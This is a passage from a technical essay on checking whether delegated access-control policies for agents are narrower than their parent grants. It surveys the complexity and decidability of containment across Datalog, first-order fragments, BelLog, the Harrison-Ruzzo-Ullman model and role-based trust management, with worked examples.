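Exponential space means memory that grows exponentially with the size of the policies, and an algorithm that uses it can take double exponential time. The third row covers the group policy, since each of its rules has at most one derived condition. Its unfoldings are chains instead of branching trees, which makes them easier to search. The check is harder in the fourth row because a short parent with helper rules can expand into an exponentially longer union of conjunctive queries.

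### Recursion that can only mark or follow paths

Containment can also be decidable when both policies are recursive, provided their recursion is limited. In monadic Datalog, every derived relation used in the recursion has a single column. The group policy has the two-column relation `in`, but a grant usually belongs to one known agent. If that agent is the finance agent, we can write:

- `covers(G) if member(finance, G)`
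- `covers(H) if covers(G), inside(G, H)`
- `may_read(D) if covers(G), grant(G, D)`

A monadic program marks individual things, in this case the groups that cover the finance agent. It cannot record arbitrary pairs, so it cannot express a rule like "as many steps down as up".

Deciding containment between monadic programs is complete for double exponential time. Bourhis and Lutz, in *Containment in Monadic Disjunctive Datalog, MMSNP, and Expressive Description Logics*, credit the proof of decidability to Cosmadakis and colleagues (1988) and the exact bound to Benedikt and colleagues (2012). They show that the complexity rises to nondeterministic double exponential time if the conclusion of a rule may contain "or", as in "every document is public or internal".

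Bourhis and colleagues prove that the check can still be done in double exponential time when only the parent is monadic and the child is any Datalog program. They extend this to parents whose derived relations have more than one column, if the values on the left of each rule always occur together in one stored fact.

FORGE's rules for tainted events are also monadic, since `tainted`, `has_secret` and `deny` each describe one event. In this policy, FORGE allows whatever the rules do not deny, so a child is narrower if it denies everything the parent denies. The containment check is therefore reversed, and the parent's `deny` program must be contained in the child's. An overseer could, in principle, decide this exactly for policies made only of such rules.

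Checking containment can take less time if the facts always form a tree, like nested folders. *Monadic Datalog Containment on Trees* (Frochaux, Grohe and Schweikardt, 2014) shows that the problem is then complete for single exponential time, provided the rules move only between directly connected nodes or neighbouring siblings. If the rules can also use a stored relation for "anywhere below", the best upper bound in the paper is double exponential time.

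Regular path queries limit recursion differently, by allowing a request if the links on some path match a regular expression. The group policy is such a query, and its expression matches one `member` link, any number of `inside` links, then one `grant` link. A child that differs only in requiring at least one `inside` link is contained in the parent, because every sequence of links that matches the child's expression also matches the parent's.

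For single path queries that only follow links forwards, the argument about grammars also works with regular expressions in place of grammars. The child is contained in the parent exactly when every string that matches the child's expression also matches the parent's. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete, as it was for text patterns.

Two-way path queries can also follow links backwards, such as from an employee up to a manager and down to the manager's other reports. If a policy can require several such paths at once, containment is complete for exponential space. When the child may be any Datalog program and the parent is a union of these multi-path queries, Barceló, Romero and Vardi give the exact complexity as double exponential time in *Does Query Evaluation Tractability Help Query Containment?*, and call it "prohibitive".

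### Uniform containment

Sagiv's *Optimizing Datalog Programs* (1988) introduced a test that works for any two Datalog programs but misses some containments. It checks a stronger property, uniform containment. Ordinary containment compares the programs on databases that hold only stored facts when evaluation begins. Uniform containment requires the parent to derive everything the child does even when the database also starts with arbitrary facts for derived relations. This includes databases with no such facts, so uniform containment implies ordinary containment and the test is sound.

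The test treats each child rule separately. The program freezes the rule's variables, enters all its conditions as facts, including those with derived relations, and runs the parent. The child passes if the parent derives the left side of every rule. Suppose a child copies the two rules for `in` but accepts only active agents:

- `in(A, G) if member(A, G), active(A)`
- `in(A, H) if in(A, G), inside(G, H)`

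Freezing the first rule gives `member(a, g)` and `active(a)`, from which the parent derives `in(a, g)`. Freezing the second gives `in(a, g)` and `inside(g, h)`, from which the parent derives `in(a, h)`, so the child passes after two short runs.

This proves containment because the parent can reproduce every derivation by the child, step by step. Once the parent has derived everything the child needed for a step, it can also derive the result of that step.

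The test fails when the parent reaches the same results by different steps. Here are two ways to define when one group lies anywhere within another. Both start with `within(G, H) if inside(G, H)`, and they differ in the second rule:

- One link at a time: `within(G, K) if within(G, H), inside(H, K)`
- Joining chains: `within(G, K) if within(G, H), within(H, K)`

Suppose the child joins chains and the parent adds one link at a time. Both programs derive the same facts from every ordinary database, so each is contained in the other, but the test still rejects the child. Freezing the child's second rule gives `within(g, h)` and `within(h, k)`. The parent can only extend a chain with an `inside` fact, and the frozen database has none, so the parent never derives `within(g, k)`.

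If the two programs swap roles, the frozen database holds `within(g, h)` and `inside(h, k)`. The parent first derives `within(h, k)` and then `within(g, k)`, so the test accepts. An issuer who expects overseers to use this test should therefore write parent grants in the form that joins chains.

In some systems, uniform containment is exactly the right comparison. One example is Paralocks, a language for policies about where a program may send data. *A Datalog Semantics for Paralocks*, by van Delft, Broberg and Sands, describes each policy as a list of people who may receive the data and the conditions, called locks, that must be open for each of them. All policies share one set of global rules, which may be recursive. For example, a global rule could be that if X acts for Y and Y acts for Z, then X acts for Z.

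Suppose a parent policy lets data flow to anyone who acts for Alice, and a child policy lets it flow to X if X acts for some Y who acts for Alice. Freezing the child gives the facts "x acts for y" and "y acts for Alice". The global rule derives "x acts for Alice" from these facts, so the parent also allows the flow, and the child is contained in the parent.

A Paralocks program can also open a lock directly, even if a global rule could derive it. "x acts for y" can therefore be true in a state without being derived by a rule, so the test gives no false rejections. The paper also relies on the restriction that no rule uses the permission to receive data as a condition for something else.

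Van Delft and colleagues also add any locks known to be open to the frozen facts, which lets more children pass. An overseer could do the same with facts sure to last as long as the grant. The test takes exponential time in the worst case because it runs the parent, and the time depends on how many columns the relations have. In the policies Van Delft and colleagues had written so far, no relation had more than two columns and no rule had more than three conditions.

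The equivalent design for agents would be a shared set of recursive group rules that neither the parent nor the child may change. Each grant could use `in` as a condition but could not redefine it. The test would then accept a child that keeps the parent's conditions and adds more, even though both grants depend on recursion.

It could still reject a narrower child. Suppose the child requires `in(finance, G)` and the parent requires `member(finance, H)` for some group H. An agent can only be in a group if it is a direct member of at least one, so the child is contained in the parent. But the frozen database contains the `in` fact and no matching `member` fact, so it doesn't satisfy the parent's requirement. Rejecting the child would be correct if administrators could enter `in` facts directly.

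### Rules without variables

The simplest recursive rules have no variables. Each fact is a yes-or-no statement, such as "the agent can read customer records", and each rule adds a fact when certain others are all true. Running these rules is fast because each fact can be added only once.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) uses these rules to describe what groups of agents can do with their combined capabilities. A capability hypergraph is a set of capabilities and the rules under which several of them jointly produce another. Given a starting set of capabilities and a list of forbidden ones, a program computes an "audit surface". This lists the permitted capabilities that the agents can reach only by combining others, and the single missing capabilities that would complete a further rule without leading to anything forbidden. It also includes a ranking of other possible additions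 by how much each would unlock.

Spera proves that a program can decide in polynomial time whether one audit surface is contained in another. The theorem applies to two given starting sets under the same rules and the same forbidden list, so a program can compute both surfaces and compare them. This is evaluation, and it doesn't require considering every possible database.

An audit surface also does not measure how much an agent may do. Suppose the only rule is that a and b together produce c, and nothing is forbidden. An agent that starts with a and b has c on its surface, because it can reach c by combining them. An agent that starts with a, b and c already has c, so c is not on its surface. The first agent starts with less, but its surface is not contained in the second agent's.

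In the proof, Spera makes the broader claim that containment between two programs without variables, over all databases, can be decided in polynomial time because it is enough to check finitely many critical cases. But the number of cases can be exponential. This containment problem is coNP-complete, so the broader claim is false unless P equals NP.

We can show this with the DNF formula used earlier for file-name patterns, "(x and not y) or (y and z) or (not x)". Let the stored fact `x1` stand for "x is true" and `x0` for "x is false", and do the same for y and z. The parent has one rule for each case of the formula:

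- `allow if x1, y0`
- `allow if y1, z1`
- `allow if x0`

The child requires at least one fact about each condition:

- `p if x1` and `p if x0`
- `q if y1` and `q if y0`
- `r if z1` and `r if z0`
- `allow if p, q, r`

Neither set of rules contains "not", because `x0` is a separate fact. The smallest databases in which the child allows the request contain exactly one fact from each pair, so they correspond to the eight ways of making x, y and z true or false. The database with `x1`, `y1` and `z0` is a counterexample, because the child allows the request and the parent refuses it. If the rule `allow if x1, z0` is added to the parent, the parent allows the request in all eight databases. It also allows the request in any larger database that contains one of these eight, because extra facts never remove a permission.

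The child is therefore contained in the parent exactly when the formula is a tautology, so containment is at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Containment is also in coNP, even with recursion, because a counterexample is a set of facts, and a program can check it quickly by running both policies on those facts.

The difficulty comes from the child's helper rules. If every child rule uses only stored facts, an overseer can freeze each rule and run the parent once per rule, which takes polynomial time. Rewriting the child above in this form gives eight rules, and each further condition doubles that count. The same growth occurs when alternatives are nested inside a conjunctive query. The uniform test also takes polynomial time, but it would reject this child even after the fourth parent rule makes it narrower, because the parent has no rules for `p`, `q` or `r`.

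## Rules with exceptions and quantifiers

Conjunctive queries and Datalog can require that certain facts are in the database, but not that a fact is missing or that something holds for everyone. Many ordinary permissions need conditions of these last two kinds. For example, an agent may chase a payment unless the customer has disputed it, or publish a report once every reviewer has approved it. Some policy languages for agents have exceptions built in. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses one that lets policy writers state that an action is "normally permitted" under some condition and rank such rules in case they conflict.

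Suppose a person P may release a file F if every reviewer of F has approved it and no reviewer of F works for P. In symbols:

`may_release(P, F) if ∀R (reviewer(R, F) → approved(R, F)) ∧ ¬∃R (reviewer(R, F) ∧ works_for(R, P))`

∀R means "for every R", ∃R means "there is some R", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A policy of this kind is a first-order policy. Database programmers routinely write such conditions. In *Queries with Guarded Negation (full version)*, Bárány, ten Cate and Otto (2012) recall Codd's theorem that the basic table operations behind SQL can express every first-order query whose answers depend only on the values in the database.

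The release rule lets anyone release a file that has no reviewers, because no reviewer has failed to approve it and none works for P. The rule must also include `∃R reviewer(R, F)` to prevent this.

### Facts that remove permissions

With conjunctive queries and Datalog, adding a fact can create a permission but never remove one. "Not" and "every" change this. Suppose the finance agent may send a reminder about an invoice if it is overdue and nobody has disputed it:

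`may_remind(I) if overdue(I), ¬disputed(I)`

| Day | Event | Facts about invoice 101 | Reminder allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | | overdue | yes |
| Tuesday | the customer disputes the invoice | overdue, disputed | no |
| Wednesday | someone deletes the dispute record | overdue | yes |

An agent that can delete dispute records can therefore restore its own permission without changing the policy. Withholding a fact can have the same effect. Halpern and Weissman, in *Using First-Order Logic to Reason about Policies*, describe a rule that lets Alice apply for a loan if she does not have bad credit. If the system treats every missing fact as false, Alice can get around the rule by withholding her credit report.

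Exceptions also make the frozen-database test unsound. Suppose the finance agent's rule is the parent, and the child allows a reminder whenever an invoice is overdue. The frozen database contains only `overdue(i)`, and the parent allows the reminder in that database, so the test accepts the child. But the child also allows reminders about overdue invoices that are disputed, which the parent forbids. To find this counterexample, a program has to add `disputed(i)` to the frozen database. For first-order policies in general, no program can compute how many extra facts and names it would have to try before ruling out a counterexample.

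### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

A first-order sentence, such as "every file has a reviewer", is a formula that is either true or false in each database. A finite model of the sentence is a finite database in which it is true. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it has a finite model.

*Trakhtenbrot's Theorem in Coq* (Kirst and Larchey-Wendling, 2021) outlines the usual proof, which, like the proof for grammars, uses records of halting runs. For any computer program, one can write a sentence whose finite models are complete records of the program's halting run, so the sentence has a finite model exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided whether a sentence has a finite model would therefore solve the halting problem.

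Kirst and Larchey-Wendling checked a proof by computer, starting from a puzzle that is simpler to encode. The puzzle has a few kinds of tile, each with one string above another. The goal is to determine whether some row of tiles, with repeats allowed, spells the same string above and below. For example, with the tiles 1 over 101, 10 over 00, and 011 over 11, laying down the first, third, second and third gives 101110011 in both rows. A proposed row is easy to check, but no program can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, because the length of the row has no limit. Kirst and Larchey-Wendling translate each set of tiles into a sentence that has a finite model exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

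They also prove that a single relation with two columns, such as `trusts`, is enough to make the question undecidable. If every relation has only one column, the question is decidable, so an overseer could always compare policies that depend only on properties of single things, such as "overdue" or "active". But most useful policies also depend on links between things.

As noted earlier, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a perfect containment check for first-order policies. To see why, take any first-order sentence S and compare two policies:

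- Child: allow every request if S is true.
- Parent: allow nothing.

The child is contained in the parent exactly when S has no finite model, so a program that decided containment for all first-order policies would also decide which sentences have finite models.

The parent in this argument allows nothing, so an overseer cannot in general decide even whether a child grant permits anything. For Datalog, the overseer can decide this question, but not containment. Extra facts never remove a Datalog permission, so the overseer can build a database with every possible fact about the names in the policy and one new name, then run the policy once. A policy that allows nothing on this database never allows anything.

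Designers who want a decidable language have to give up some policies, because a new notation for the same policies does not avoid the theorem. *An Extension of Trakhtenbrot's Theorem* (2021) proves that the problem stays undecidable for any part of first-order logic that can still express every first-order property of finite databases, provided that a program can recognise its sentences and combine them with "and".

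### Finite and infinite databases

Logicians usually allow infinite models, in which case a program can search for proofs instead of counterexamples. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every sentence that is true in all structures, finite or infinite, has a proof, so a program that lists all proofs will eventually find it. *The umbilical cord of finite model theory* (2023) explains that no reasonable proof system does the same for sentences that are true in all finite databases. As with Datalog, combining such a system with the search for counterexamples would decide containment, which is impossible.

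| States of the facts | If the child is contained in the parent | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Finite databases only | no method confirms every case | a search finds a counterexample |
| Infinite databases as well | a search finds a proof | no method detects every case |

The finite and unrestricted versions of the question have different answers for some policies. *The Triguarded Fragment* (Kieroński, Rudolph and Šimkus, 2026) gives a sentence that has only infinite models. It requires that the South Pole is south of the North Pole, that nothing is south of itself, that "south of" is transitive, and that whenever one place is south of another, a third lies between them. No finite database has enough places to satisfy all four conditions, so a child that allows requests only when the sentence is true never allows anything on a finite database. An ordinary proof cannot establish that the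 child never allows anything, because the proof would also have to hold for infinite databases, where the sentence can be true.

An ordinary proof of containment covers both finite and infinite databases. As with mappings, the delegating agent could supply such a proof for the overseer to check, though it would still have to find one. This method would miss only those containments that depend on the database being finite, which are probably rare among access rules.

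Some fragments of first-order logic have the finite model property, meaning that every sentence with a model has a finite one. In these fragments, the overseer can search for a proof and a finite counterexample in parallel, and one of the searches will always end. Known results also limit how large the smallest counterexample can be.

### "There is" before "for every"

A program can decide containment by looking for a model of the sentence "the child allows this request and the parent refuses it", in which the requested file and the requester are fixed names. The method works if the child's policy and the negation of the parent's policy both belong to a decidable language.

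Bernays and Schönfinkel studied sentences in which every "there is" comes before every "for every", with no functions such as "the manager of x". The negation of such a sentence has the opposite order. The child must therefore put "there is" first, and the parent must put "for every" first. For example:

- Child: `∃M (signed(M, F) ∧ ∀R (reviewer(R, F) → reports(R, M)))`
- Parent: `∀R (reviewer(R, F) → ∃M (reports(R, M) ∧ signed(M, F)))`

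The child allows a file to be released if one manager has signed it and every reviewer reports to that manager. The parent allows it if every reviewer reports to someone who has signed the file, and different reviewers may report to different people.

A counterexample needs the file f, the manager m whom the child requires, and a reviewer r who does not report to anyone who has signed f. The other requirements all have the form "for every", so deleting people from the database cannot make them false. Any counterexample can therefore be reduced to one that contains only f, m and r. The child requires every reviewer to report to m, so r reports to m, who has signed f. This contradicts the choice of r, so there is no counterexample and the child is contained in the parent.

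The same method does not cover the reverse comparison, because both policies then have their quantifiers in the wrong order. Here a counterexample is easy to find by hand, with two reviewers who report to different managers, both of whom have signed. In general, though, an overseer can rely on this method to show that a child is strictly narrower only if both policies qualify for both roles. A policy qualifies for both if it never puts one kind of quantifier inside the other. The release rule at the start of this section is an example.

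The smallest counterexample contains at most as many things as there are fixed names and relevant variables in the two policies, but the number of possible facts about those things can be much larger. With ten things, a two-column relation has 100 possible facts and a ten-column relation has ten billion. If the number of columns has a fixed limit, containment is in Π₂ᵖ, the class mentioned earlier for order comparisons. Without a limit, it is complete for coNEXPTIME, so every failure has a counterexample of at most exponential size that a program can check in exponential time. Some SMT solvers include methods for policies of this form, so it is probably the most practical choice for an overseer whose policies fit it.

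### Two variables, or a guard

*Analysis of logics with arithmetic* (2025) describes two other ways to make a logic decidable. One allows only two variables, and the other restricts what a quantifier may range over.

A two-variable policy may use quantifiers in any order and reuse its variables, but it cannot refer to more than two unknown things at once. The file and the requester do not count, because the program treats them as fixed names. Either policy in the comparison may take this form. *Towards a more efficient approach for the satisfiability of two-variable logic* (2021) notes that a satisfiable sentence has a model of at most exponential size. Containment is therefore coNEXPTIME-complete, and trying every candidate database would take double exponential time. The paper gives methods whose time bound is significantly lower.

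Administrators often want rules such as "at least two managers have approved". Pratt-Hartmann shows in *Complexity of the Two-Variable Fragment with (Binary Coded) Counting Quantifiers* that adding "at least", "at most" and "exactly" with fixed numbers to two-variable logic does not raise the complexity class, even though some of the resulting sentences have only infinite models.

Nested groups are harder to accommodate. The statement "if A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C" needs three variables. Pratt-Hartmann proves in *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for Two-Variable, First-Order Logic with one Transitive Relation* (2017) that finite satisfiability remains decidable if the language has one built-in relation with this property. It becomes undecidable if the language also has one equivalence relation, such as "in the same department as".

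In the guarded fragment, policies can have any number of variables, but each quantifier needs a guard, which is a fact that mentions all the unknowns in the part of the policy the quantifier governs. In "every reviewer of F has approved it", the guard is `reviewer(R, F)`. As *Querying the Guarded Fragment* (2013) recounts, Andréka, van Benthem and Németi introduced this language, and Grädel proved that deciding whether a sentence has a model is complete for double exponential time. If the number of columns has a fixed limit, this falls to single exponential time. The same bounds apply to containment. The fragment also has the finite model property.

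Bárány and colleagues study a related language, guarded negation, which restricts "not" instead of the quantifiers. A policy can negate a condition only if it has at most one unknown or all its unknowns appear in a single fact. In their example, a query can select authors who have not published any book with Elsevier, because that is a property of one author. It cannot select all pairs of an author and a title where the author did not publish the book, because the two need not appear together in any record.

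The following table shows which conditions for releasing a file each language can express. "Parent only" means the condition can appear in the parent's policy but not in the child's.

| Condition | "There is" before "for every" | Two variables | Guarded | Guarded negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every reviewer has approved the file | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Every reviewer reports to someone who has signed the file | parent only | yes | yes | yes |
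| Every board member has approved every attachment | yes | yes | no | no |
| Someone who signed the file belongs to a circle of three people, each of whom trusts the next | yes | no | no | yes |

The condition about attachments has no guard because no single fact has to contain both a board member and an attachment before the approval exists. The trust circle needs three variables, but guarded negation allows it because it uses no "not". Guarded negation includes every union of conjunctive queries.

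Deciding containment with guarded negation is complete for double exponential time, and if containment fails, there is a finite counterexample. Bárány and colleagues prove the same bound for a version of Datalog that has guarded negation and includes monadic Datalog. An overseer could therefore compare policies that mark nested groups and also make exceptions. Bárány and colleagues also found that most uses of negation in standard SQL benchmarks are guarded. This suggests the restriction would exclude few ordinary policies, although the benchmarks contain business queries rather than access rules.

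Kieroński and colleagues combine the guarded and two-variable languages by requiring guards only for parts of a sentence with three or more unknowns. The combination could express the first three conditions in the table. It keeps the finite model property if rules use equality only in limited ways, but becomes undecidable if they can use it freely. Each of the original languages stays decidable with equality, so a designer cannot assume that combining two decidable languages produces another decidable language.

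### Halpern and Weissman's tractable rules

Halpern and Weissman collected rules from libraries, US medical privacy law and Social Security law, and wrote them in first-order logic. Each rule has the form "for all x₁ to xₘ, if a condition holds, then this subject may (or may not) perform this action". They asked whether a permission follows from a set of rules and given facts, and whether the rules contradict one another. Any fact not given may be true or false.

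The first question is undecidable if conditions can put "there is" inside "for every" or the reverse, or if they can use functions freely. But all the policies that Halpern and Weissman collected need only "for every". For example, a library rule that lets anyone accompanied by a librarian enter the stacks can be written as "for every person x and every person y, if y is a librarian and accompanies x, then x may enter".

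Even without nested quantifiers or functions, the question can be as hard as any in Π₂ᵖ. One source of difficulty is a condition that appears both with and without "not":

- Alice may cry if she is happy.
- Alice may cry if she is not happy.

If Alice's mood is unknown, neither rule gives her permission by itself, but together they do. Halpern and Weissman call a condition like her mood bipolar. If there are no bipolar conditions and no equality, and the known facts are plain statements about particular things, a permission follows from the rules only if it follows from a single rule. If each rule also mentions only the subject and the details of the action, checking whether a permission follows takes nearly linear time.

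Their language, Lithium, relaxes these limits by allowing some equality and one bipolar condition or conclusion per rule. Two in one rule can produce infinitely many consequences. For example, "if x may play and y is x's boss, then y may play" permits Alice's boss, that person's boss and so on. Halpern and Weissman report that all the applications they examined fit Lithium after some rewriting, mainly to replace defined terms such as "adult" with their definitions.

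An overseer can use their first question to decide containment, which they did not study, when each child rule is a list of conditions, with or without "not", and the parent's rules only grant permissions and depend only on facts. The overseer replaces each variable in the child rule with a new constant, enters the rule's conditions as the known facts, and checks whether the parent's rules imply the permission. For the child that allows reminders about all overdue invoices, the only known fact is `overdue(i)`. The parent also requires that nobody has disputed the invoice, which is unknown, so the permission does not follow and the overseer rejects the child. If the child also requires `¬disputed(I)`, the permission follows.

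Treating unlisted facts as unknown instead of false repairs the frozen-database test. If the parent has no bipolar conditions and no equality, the overseer only has to look for one parent rule whose conditions, including those with "not", all map to conditions of the child. The search can still take time exponential in the number of parent variables that do not appear in the request, but Halpern and Weissman expect fewer than three of these in practice.

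### Conflicts and gaps

Halpern and Weissman also object to languages that treat every action as forbidden unless a rule permits it. Suppose a hospital lets nurses park in Lot A, which no federal regulation mentions. If unmentioned actions are forbidden, the hospital appears to break the law. An overseer can usually treat actions that a parent grant doesn't mention as forbidden. This fails when a grant combines several people's policies, because an action missing from one person's policy should not always be forbidden when another person permits it.

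*Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi) compares permissions and denials separately. It defines a child as contained in a parent if the parent permits everything the child permits and the child denies everything the parent denies. A child that drops one of the parent's explicit denials fails this test even if it permits nothing new.

*Decentralized Composite Access Control* (Tsankov, Marinovic and colleagues, 2014) introduced BelLog, a language with four possible decisions: grant, deny, gap (no policy applies) and conflict (policies disagree). BelLog extends Datalog, so people can delegate authority along chains of any length, and it lets them choose how to combine the results. A child is contained in its parent if its decision is never more permissive than the parent's. Deny is the least permissive decision and grant the most.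 Gap and conflict lie between them, and neither is more permissive than the other.

In the main example, several project leaders control access to shared files. If the leaders' policies conflict, the system grants access only to project leaders. If no policy applies, it grants access only to public files. An administrator wants to confirm that a person who is not known to be a leader never gets access when the leaders' policies conflict. This is a containment question in which the parent denies everything, restricted to states of the facts where the leaders' policies conflict.

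The requirement does not always hold. Suppose the leaders disagree about Fred's request to read a public file, and the system has no information about whether Fred is a leader. The rule for conflicts then returns a gap, so the rule for gaps applies and grants access because the file is public. If the system always has information about who is a leader, the requirement holds.

Tsankov and colleagues give the cost of each kind of question when the number of columns and variables has a fixed limit:

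| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| What does the policy decide for this request, given the facts? | polynomial time |
| Is the child contained in the parent for one fixed list of people and objects? | coNP-complete |
| Is it contained for every possible list? | undecidable |
| Is it contained for every possible list, if all stored facts have one column? | in coNEXPTIME |

If the list of people and objects is fixed, there are finitely many possible facts, and a counterexample assigns a value to each. But the answer may change when someone adds a person or an object, as with "crm.*" in Asor's tokens, so a system that keeps creating files and agents would have to repeat the check each time.

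Some two-column relations can be rewritten to fit the one-column restriction. In BelLog, `hr(ann, fred)` means that Ann has stated that Fred works in human resources. If the set of people who issue such statements is fixed, an administrator can replace this relation with a one-column relation for each issuer, such as `hr_ann(fred)`. The restriction still rules out links between objects, so it excludes the project leaders' rule that access to a folder extends to its subfolders.

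BelLog can also express whether someone can gain access by withholding a fact. In one example, Ann accepts a person as a researcher if someone in human resources vouches for them and they are not on a list of revoked people. Tsankov and colleagues compare this policy under two sets of facts. Both sets have the same revocation list, but the second may contain additional facts supplied by the requester. The policy under the first set is contained in the policy under the second, so a requester cannot gain access by supplying less. This depends on the system keeping the revocation list, because a requester who had to supply the revocation record could gain access by leaving it out. An overseer could also ask whether an agent that receives a child grant can gain access by deleting facts, such as the dispute records.

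## Permissions that are used up or changed over time

An agent that deletes a dispute record changes the facts, and containment already covers every state of the facts. But it assumes that the two policies stay as they were when the overseer compared them. In practice, managers add agents to roles, agents pass on rights they have just received, and each payment uses up part of a daily limit. Whether the child is narrower then becomes three questions:

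- Under the present rules: is the child contained in the parent?
- Across rule changes: does this stay true in every state that permitted changes to the rules can reach?
- Over sequences: does the parent allow every whole sequence of actions that the child allows?

Suppose a parent permission allows transfers totaling at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient, and a child permission allows transfers of at most $500 each. An overseer who compared single transfers at the start of the day would accept the child as narrower. After two $500 transfers to the same recipient, the parent no longer allows transfers to that recipient that day, but the child still does.

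### Rights that agents can pass on

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied what happens when the holders of rights can change who has them. They describe a system by an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. In one example, Sam has created two files and given Joe some access to them:

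| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

Commands change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. The command Sam used to share Data checks whether he owns the file and, if he does, enters "read" in Joe's cell. Joe cannot use this command to share Data further because he does not own the file. In a system of agents, a command might let one agent create another and copy some of its own rights to the new agent.

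A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a matrix cell that did not contain it. This counts as a leak even if the same command then deletes the right, because a program could copy the data in between. The matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. If nobody has the right at the start, checking safety means checking containment across rule changes, with a parent that gives the right to nobody.

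No program can answer this question for every system. Harrison and colleagues prove this by using commands to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a row of cells, each containing one symbol, and a head that is positioned at one of them. At each step, the machine's state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters, and whether the head moves left or right.

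In the matrix, each of the machine's tape cells becomes a subject that owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. If the head is on that cell, they also record the machine's state. A right called "end" marks the last cell.

If a machine in state q reads symbol X, it might have an instruction to write Y, move left and enter state p. The matching command applies to two subjects if the first owns the second and the second has the rights q and X over itself. The command replaces the second subject's X with Y, deletes its q, and gives p to the first subject.

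| Subject | Rights over itself before | Rights over itself after |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | W | W, p |
| s2 | X, q | Y |
| s3 | Y | Y |
| s4 | Z, end | Z, end |

If the head moves right past the last cell, another command creates a new subject and moves the "end" mark to it. At most one command can apply at any time, so the matrix simulates the machine step by step. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no program can decide, for every machine, whether it will.

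The question is undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, because one universal Turing machine can run every program. An overseer therefore cannot avoid the problem by writing a special checker for each system. If no command can create subjects or objects, the question becomes decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete.

It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation. Such a command cannot both create an agent and give it rights, which excludes most delegation. Harrison and colleagues classified this case as NP-complete when the commands are part of the input. *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2013) corrects an error in the proof that this case is in NP. The original proof ignores deletions, but deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li also question whether that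 definition is meaningful and propose others.

To prove that a particular system is safe, an overseer has to say which subjects to trust, because an owner who may share a file can always "leak" it. Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before the test. This can hide real leaks, because it also deletes the rights in those subjects' rows and columns, which untrusted subjects might have used in commands.

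### Roles that other people control

Li, Mitchell and Winsborough, in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, raise this objection and replace the deletion with a list of which rules may change. They study trust management, a form of access control in which many parties publish rules and delegate decisions to one another. Each party defines its own roles, and a role is a set of members. For example, `company.invoices` could be the agents that the company lets read invoices. There are four kinds of statement:

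- Member: `ops.billing ← agent7` puts agent7 in the role.
- Inclusion: `company.invoices ← ops.billing` adds every member of another role.
- Intersection: `company.invoices ← ops.billing ∩ security.cleared` adds those who are in both roles.
- Linking: `company.invoices ← company.partner.agents` adds every agent that any of the company's partners lists in its own `agents` role.

A state is the set of statements in force at one time. A growth restriction on a role prevents anyone from adding statements that define it, and a shrink restriction prevents anyone from removing them. Role A contains role B if every member of B is also a member of A in every state that the restrictions permit.

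Take three roles. The company decides who may read invoices, the finance agent decides who may read overdue ones, and the operations team lists the billing agents:

- Parent: `company.invoices ← ops.billing`
- Child: `finance.overdue ← ops.billing`
- `ops.billing ← agent7`

Currently, agent7 is the only member of all three roles, so the child is contained in the parent. Whether it stays contained depends on the restrictions.

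| Restrictions | A change they permit | Child still contained? |
|---|---|---|
| None on the child's growth | add `finance.overdue ← agent9` | no, agent9 is only in the child |
| None on the parent's shrinking | remove `company.invoices ← ops.billing` | no, agent7 is only in the child |
| The child may not grow and the parent may not shrink | add `ops.billing ← agent9` | yes, agent9 joins both |

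With both restrictions in place, the operations team can add or remove any billing agent without breaking containment. Agents can enter `finance.overdue` only through `ops.billing`, and every member of `ops.billing` is also in `company.invoices`. The parent may also grow and the child may shrink, since neither change can produce a counterexample.

An organisation can still change a role that it has restricted. Li and colleagues suggest restricting the roles that the organisation controls and repeating the analysis before anyone changes them. The finance agent could still propose adding agent9 to its role, but the overseer would check the result first.

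In their example, managers always have access to a resource and may delegate it, but only to employees. The human resources department can appoint new managers and programmers at any time, so no fixed list of people with access can be guaranteed. Even Eve, an outsider, could gain access if the company hired her. But everyone with access is an employee in every reachable state, provided that certain roles are not allowed to grow and the statement making managers employees stays in place. For an overseer, this containment result is more useful than a list of names, which would be out of date after the next appointment.

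### How hard role containment is

A program can easily decide whether one named agent can ever enter a role. Extra statements never remove a member, so the program can add every statement the restrictions permit, using one invented name for all outsiders, and evaluate the result. This takes time proportional to at most the cube of the number of statements. Containment is harder to decide because a new statement may add members to the child, the parent or both, so checking the largest or smallest state is not enough.

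| Statements in use | Complexity of containment |
|---|---|
| Members and inclusions | polynomial time |
| Members, inclusions and intersections | coNP-complete |
| Members, inclusions and links | PSPACE-complete |
| All four | in coNEXPTIME |

Several statements for the same role act as "or", and an intersection acts as "and", so together they can express the tautology problem from the section on file-name patterns. Links cause a different difficulty, because a chain of them can lead through many parties. Li and colleagues write each route by which a new member could enter a role as a string of names. If no statement may be removed, the child is contained in the parent exactly when every string for the child is also a string for the parent. Checking this means comparing regular languages, as with regular expressions. If statements may be removed, the program repeats the test for each permitted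 set of remaining statements.

With all four kinds, Li and colleagues prove that whenever containment fails, there is a counterexample of at most exponential size, but they do not establish the exact complexity.

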